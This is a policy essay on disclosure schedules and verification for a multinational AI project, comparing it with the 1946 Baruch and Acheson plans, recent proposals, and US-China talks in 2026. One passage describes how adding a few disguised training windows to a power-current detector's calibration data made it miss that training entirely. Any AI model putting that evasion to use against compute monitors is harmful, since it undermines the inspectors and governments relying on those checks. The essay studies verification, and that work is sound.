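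The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau for AI, and none has appeared since. The lack of a plateau now affects how much a four-month lead is worth. If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement might speed up the next, and a small lead could grow into a large one. This feedback loop depends mainly on how much additional progress a given increase in research effort produces, and Epoch AI's essay reports estimates on both sides of the threshold. It adds that a shortage of compute for large experiments might prevent the loop. Governments would guard training methods much more closely if they expected the loop to occur.

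### What inspectors can check

Another difference Zaidi and Dafoe list is that nuclear activities are easier to verify. A country can detect another's nuclear tests without its help, but outsiders can observe much less of an AI training run. Since 2021 researchers have studied how governments could check compliance with an AI agreement, and their findings limit what a stage of disclosure could depend on.

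Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could verify the location of AI chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Like uranium in the Board's plan, chips are scarce and inspectors can follow them from the source.

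Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that nobody was using known chips for a large training run. The owner could log everything the chips did, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to test the log, then check whether the unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden run. But they would have to rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, and none exists. Another approach would limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could be used to answer users' questions but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Advances in training across several sites make all of this harder, because medium-sized data centres could share a run.

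*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification methods into six layers. The first three are security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by governments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues thought states could start the last three with little preparation, though it is unclear how well these would work. States could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

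The most detailed experiment so far shows both the promise of the technical methods and a serious weakness. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, answered requests or trained a model. He fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, so it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

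The detector depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors would have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of disguised training. It raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. Testing the detector on undisguised training would not have revealed it either, because the detector still caught that. The experiment used one chip and a tiny model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the detector.

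The Board objected to relying on inspection because a plant looks the same whatever its owner intends. Similarly, an AI chip can answer a customer's questions or train a weapon designer's model. Kimpson's results suggest that outsiders may be able to tell training from other uses, but not yet what the training is for.

There are few ways to tell whether someone has copied a model's weights. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data passing through a data centre's external cables. Auditors could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. The system is still a design, and they expect a few engineers would need some months to build a demonstration. It would cover only the cables fitted with the devices. According to *Hardware-Level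 Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proving what a chip has run without revealing the code or weights also needs further research.

| Claim that a stage might depend on | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Declared chips are where their owner says | Yes, with physical inspections |
| A state has no hidden data centre | Partly, by tracking chip production and through intelligence work |
| Known chips are not doing a large training run | With difficulty, and most methods need years of development |
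| The model that inspectors tested is the one in use | Perhaps soon, but not reliably against a determined state |
| Nobody has copied the weights | No |
| Nobody is developing better training methods | No, if the experiments need only a few chips |

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s, so governments could not verify a ban on small-scale research by inspecting hardware. They could monitor the researchers instead. He puts the number of important researchers at roughly tens of thousands and suggests interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. But he expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and these would be easier to copy and harder to find than people.

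## Disclosure schedules for a multinational AI project

Every stage of a disclosure schedule needs a test that other governments can check, but for AI they can check only a few things. Several groups have nevertheless designed multinational AI projects or treaties that might lead to one. They have written much more about who may train models and how members would vote than about when each member would learn the project's secrets.

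### Disclosure terms in published proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. This monopoly on the dangerous activity resembles the one planned for the Authority in 1946, and the consortium's members would ban large training runs everywhere else.

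The Board of Consultants wanted governments to be thoroughly informed of the Authority's work at all times, but Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from member countries. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing classified information. One reason for this secrecy is that the consortium might look for ways to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model. If such a method leaked, developers could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. Some safety research is therefore hazardous to share, which complicates any schedule that releases safety methods early.

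Members would mostly receive products. The first would be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, which the consortium would check for safety and then distribute to all members. Profits from more general systems would come later. A government could join the ban on outside training without ever seeing the advanced research, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the economic benefits and added safety to be reason enough to join. They set no date or test for admitting more members to the research. Another version of the plan, in *Taking control* (2023), includes security clearances, an isolated network and strict access policies.

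*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines a more open precedent, the satellite organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964. Members had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data from the start. The Americans probably lost little by sharing these, because European governments had considered building a rival system and found that their technology was not good enough. For AI, Forethought suggests full technical access for a few founding members and more limited access for countries that join later, but it does not discuss how a later member might earn full access.

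Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most detailed terms, in a plain-English draft treaty that it presents as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making AI chips. The project would pay one or more companies to develop the AI. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Countries outside the project that stopped training the most advanced models could pay to use some of its models over the internet without receiving the weights.

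Releasing weights would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them, so together they would have just enough. These voting rules set no timetable. Forethought does not say when the contractor would teach its training methods to other members, although the project would own whatever the contractor developed for it. The treaty's main deadline is for replacing its interim terms with permanent ones, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

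Researchers at MIRI want to stop the most dangerous work instead of sharing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research on better algorithms. A joint project appears only as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions.

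Scher and colleagues still expect some sensitive information to leak during verification, and they list these leaks among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of the American lead. They would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. They do not specify in the main text which facts governments would exchange at each stage, and the stages differ mainly in how much governments have to give up.

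ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay from a campaign group, comes closer to recommending early disclosure. It compares the Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their nuclear forces. The essay suggests shared technical standards, shared code repositories and outside audits as first steps to build trust. It does not specify what code the repositories would hold, which matters because code for testing a model would be fairly safe to share, but code for training one might be a company's most valuable asset.

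*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* depends less on sharing technology, because it would leave development to companies with shareholders in many countries. Shareholders receive profits, and sometimes votes, but do not normally see a company's technical secrets, so foreign investors could gain from AGI without learning how to build it.

None of these groups' main proposals ties particular secrets to particular tests the way Acheson's letter did in 1946. The omission may be deliberate, since the Acheson committee also left the details to negotiators. But the Soviet delegates judged the American plan largely by the order of its steps, and a government invited to join an AI project would probably want to know the order too.

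### Official talks up to December 2026

Talks between the United States and China have covered much less than a joint project. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during their trade consultations. A few days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents.

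*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But the Chinese announcement still calls it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which prints both countries' texts. Both texts committed the governments to "exchange views" and expected the next exchange by the end of November.

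Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, described a more specific plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the talks have come to a planned technical disclosure.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told an interviewer that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but admitted that they had not defined them, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. At the summit he rejected any "globalist"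 regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination to keep it under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. The two leaders' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. None of the commitments officials described from September through November involved sharing model weights or training methods. The proposed exchange on testing could serve as a first disclosure, but the governments have not agreed on anything to follow it.

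### An illustrative schedule in four stages

The following illustrative schedule applies the order of disclosure in Acheson's letter to a multinational AI project. It does not come from any of the proposals. The leader is the country whose companies have the best models and the most chips, and the partners are the other members.

| Stage | What the leader discloses | Test for entering the stage | What the partners give | What each side holds after a collapse |
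|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks | Facts needed to judge the plan, including summaries of hazard tests | Governments accept rules on confidentiality and declare their large data centres | Locations and numbers of chips; their own test summaries | Everyone keeps their models, methods and chips |
| On ratification | Methods for testing models, monitoring their use and protecting weights | The necessary governments have ratified, and inspectors have counted the declared chips | Money, access for inspectors, and an end to large training runs outside the project | Partners keep the safety methods; the leader keeps its training methods, best weights and larger stock of chips |
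| When joint work starts | Training methods | A joint data centre is ready, and inspectors can detect large training runs elsewhere | Chips, electricity, researchers and their own training methods | Partners keep the methods for good; the leader keeps its best weights and most of its chips |
| At the end | The most capable weights and the details of hazardous results | Security tests show that no member can unlock the weights alone | The same protection for their own weights, and joint control of project data centres on their soil | Partners may be able to run the best model; the leader can train another |

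During the talks, delegates would need to know which dangers the leader's tests had found, how much computing its best models had used, and how well inspection methods worked. Companies often keep the computing figures to themselves, so the leader would be disclosing something new even at this stage. The leader could announce that a model had passed a certain level of hacking ability without showing how it carried out the attacks, though partners would still learn that the attacks were possible.

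The release on ratification benefits the leader as well as its partners, because a foreign laboratory that guards its weights properly is less likely to lose them to criminals or to a government outside the agreement. But good security also keeps out the leader's own spies, and intelligence work is one of the few ways to find a hidden data centre. Teaching partners to protect their secrets would therefore make it somewhat harder to catch one that cheated. The warning from Hausenloy and colleagues also applies here, so somebody would have to review each safety method and hold back any that could make models more capable.

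Training methods are the hardest item to place in the schedule. Like the Authority proposed in 1946, an AI project would need some of the leader's methods for planning before the joint data centre opened. But if the leader insisted on the test in the table, joint work might wait for years while researchers developed ways to detect large training runs. If it waived the test, a partner could secretly use the methods at home.

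The leader could soften this choice by releasing methods according to how easily others could find them. It could share early whatever a small team could rediscover, and hold the methods that depend on large experiments until joint work was under way. Smyth and Tolman applied a similar test in 1945.

The last stage depends on whether partners receive whole copies of the weights. A partner with a whole copy would keep it permanently if the project collapsed. Under Forethought's proposal, each of the nine founders would hold only a part. If the United States withdrew, any six of the other eight could still unlock the model and run it on the project's chips outside America. The American government could not unlock it alone, but the American company that had trained it could probably train another.

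Splitting the weights protects them only in storage. A model normally has to be in usable form in a computer's memory while it answers questions, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to extract it. Forethought acknowledges that the technology may not be ready and also proposes kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use.

The leader should disclose some hazardous results before the last stage. If a model found serious weaknesses in the software that runs power stations, the partners would need an immediate warning to protect their own stations. The leader could tell them which software to repair and withhold the working attack until the last stage.

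### Concessions that the leader cannot reverse

Soviet diplomats complained in 1946 that their country would have to open its territory early, while the Americans kept their bombs until late. The AI schedule has some of the same imbalance. The leader can't take back its early disclosures, but it loses little by making them. The partners admit inspectors and stop their own large training runs on ratification, and they then fall further behind every month unless the leader stops too.

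Forethought's draft would have all members ban the most advanced training outside the project. The United States would give up much less under this ban than a partner with a promising programme of its own, because the contractor would probably be an American company and half the project's computing would be on American soil. The examples Forethought gives of possible contractors are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

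The partners' data centres are probably less sensitive than Soviet uranium mines were, because large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But inspectors would learn how each one gets its power and how well it is protected. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let governments go beyond sanctions to disrupt a forbidden AI programme, and Forethought lists strikes on data centres among the threats countries might make against an American project. A partner that expected such an attack would have good reason to delay inspections.

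The leader could respond with a physical concession at the ratification stage. Forethought's plan has two that could come this early: placing half the project's chips in partner countries, and giving the partners kill switches for the chips in the leader's territory. Moving chips abroad is difficult to reverse, but it also strengthens any partner that later leaves. As newer chips made the old ones less valuable, the leader would have to repeat the concession.

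A kill switch reduces what the leader could gain by leaving, and it does not improve anyone else's programme. According to the model of sequential concessions, steps of this kind, such as storing new explosive material as bars, were preferable in 1946. But the leader would control the buildings, and if American engineers could remove the kill switch in an afternoon, it would be no better than the token guard that the Board expected at Oak Ridge.

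### Certification of each stage

Baruch's team would have let a simple majority of the UN Commission declare a stage complete. Forethought's draft would also use a simple majority for ordinary questions, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could decide them alone. Major decisions, including the choice of contractor, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights, need two-thirds. The list of major decisions does not include certifying that inspection works well enough for joint training to begin. It does include "enforcement", which arguably covers certification, but partners would be wise to have certification added by name.

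Scher and colleagues give the decisions to a council that would begin with only two members, the United States and China. If both had to agree, either could stop the schedule by refusing to certify a stage. This would protect China much better than Baruch's plan would have protected the Soviet Union, but it would also allow endless delay.

Intelsat's interim agreements contained a partial remedy for delay. According to Forethought, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes and another 12.5 per cent. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The European members could therefore delay these decisions but not block them for good. No such rule limited the American veto, and the interim terms guaranteed the Americans more than half the votes. Permanent agreements capped their share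 at 40 per cent from 1973.

An AI project would need a deadline that binds the leader as well as its partners. For example, inspectors could certify whatever they can count, such as chips and cameras. The next disclosure would then follow automatically after 60 days unless a majority of members, including at least one partner, voted to postpone it. A leader might refuse to sign such a rule because it would lose the power to stop halfway, but the partners would at least learn of the refusal before they admitted any inspectors.

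### Company secrets and national law

An American president today would have less to offer than Truman did, because companies own the best models. Forethought's draft would give the project ownership of the work it pays for. It does not mention methods a contractor developed earlier, which would be the main item at the joint-work stage. The government would have to buy them, negotiate for them, or persuade Congress to compel their disclosure.

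Export rules are another obstacle. Forethought reports that Intelsat struggled to get technical information from American military satellites because of arms export rules, and expects similar restrictions to make an AI project with many member countries harder to manage. It thinks a project limited to the Five Eyes countries would have fewer legal problems. A stage that brought in other countries might therefore need new legislation even if every technical test had succeeded.

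American policy is moving away from sharing computing power with China. On 16 November 2026, three days before the summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as expecting the restrictions to curtail remote access. A joint data centre open to Chinese researchers would give them much of the access these rules are meant to prevent.

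Political changes also make a long schedule harder to promise. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes an economist, Guo Shan, who thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he has promised Xi. Trump has about two years left in office, so a schedule of three or four years would need his successor's support. That successor would find it harder to abandon a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate than a private understanding between two presidents, but the treaty would be much harder to obtain.

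### Keeping pace with the technology

The 1946 schedule assumed that a secret on the list would still be valuable when its stage arrived. Forethought regards Intelsat as a quick negotiation, but its first agreements came two years after the American law that authorised it. Suppose an AI project also took two years, and open models stayed four months behind the best closed ones, the gap Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. When governments signed, anyone could download a model as good as the leader's best from four months earlier, so most of the models the leader had set out to protect would no longer be worth protecting.

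Governments could avoid this by defining each stage by the age of the secrets. When joint work started, for instance, partners might receive every training method more than a year old. At the last stage, they would get access to each new model within two months of its completion. The delay would have to be shorter than the project's lead over open models, or the partners would receive only what they could already download. A project that kept its models in-house might have a longer lead, which would allow longer delays.

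The tests would age as well. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose begins at 10^24 operations, and runs of fewer than 10^22 need neither approval nor monitoring. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 operations when the agreement began would fall below the monitored level after about four years, because

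*t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2.

If the fall is tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, it would take two years. Scher and colleagues would let governments lower the limits, and would restrict research to slow the fall. But a multinational project would exist partly to do such research, so its own discoveries would keep weakening the test its members relied on to trust one another. The members would need to review the limits on fixed dates, probably every year, and somebody would again have to decide whether the new limits were strict enough.

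### The case for sharing early

The Board of Consultants gave the oldest argument for early release, that a body needs knowledge to build the safeguards that would justify sharing that knowledge with it. ControlAI makes a related argument about trust when it recommends shared standards, code and audits as first measures. Bessent accepts a narrow version of the argument for testing methods but opposes giving up the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded from the atomic case that secrecy was likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in attempts at international control. Groves's secret evidence about uranium is one example.

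The history of Intelsat suggests a more self-interested argument. According to Forethought, all the parties expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States accepted less influence later in exchange for speed and control at the beginning. A leader in AI could similarly trade its methods, while other governments still wanted them, for inspections and limits on training. The argument is stronger for AI than for satellites because open models catch up within months. It is weaker if the leader expects its advantage to grow, and Forethought notes that the United States might then be less willing to make this trade.

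Partners have their own reason to want early sharing. If AI systems began to do most AI research, the leader might advance so quickly that it no longer needed the project by the last stage. Forethought proposes kill switches and split weights to guard against the leader abandoning its partners, and gives the example of the United States taking over the data centres after creating AGI. If the schedule left the weights until last, partners would have to trust the leader to share them when it had little need of the partners.

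### The case for sharing late

Hausenloy and colleagues would hold back research until it had been vetted, and would limit the most advanced work to a small number of carefully selected people. They worry about misuse by anyone who obtains the results, whatever government that person works for. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Forethought also accepts that involving more countries could make information harder to secure.

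Bessent is cautious because of competition. He argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This argument applies more to rivals than to allies. An ally such as Britain or Japan could use early access to strengthen its defences, and the United States would lose little unless the secrets leaked. Stolen weights would also help an attacker less if it already had a capable open model, so the value of the lead depends on how far ahead the closed models are.

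The strongest reason for late sharing is that a leader cannot recover a file it shared too early. If it shares too late, it loses some trust, but it can make up for this by sharing more. This reasoning is hard to fault for complete sets of weights and for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon. It is much less persuasive for testing and security methods, which the leader wants other countries to use anyway.

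Whether to share training methods early or late depends on facts that governments do not have. If the leader's advantage lasts only a few months, sharing late protects little and may lose it the partners' cooperation. If automated research is about to turn a small lead into a large one, the methods could be the most valuable secrets in the project. That would give the leader its strongest reason to withhold them and the partners their strongest reason to refuse to join without them.
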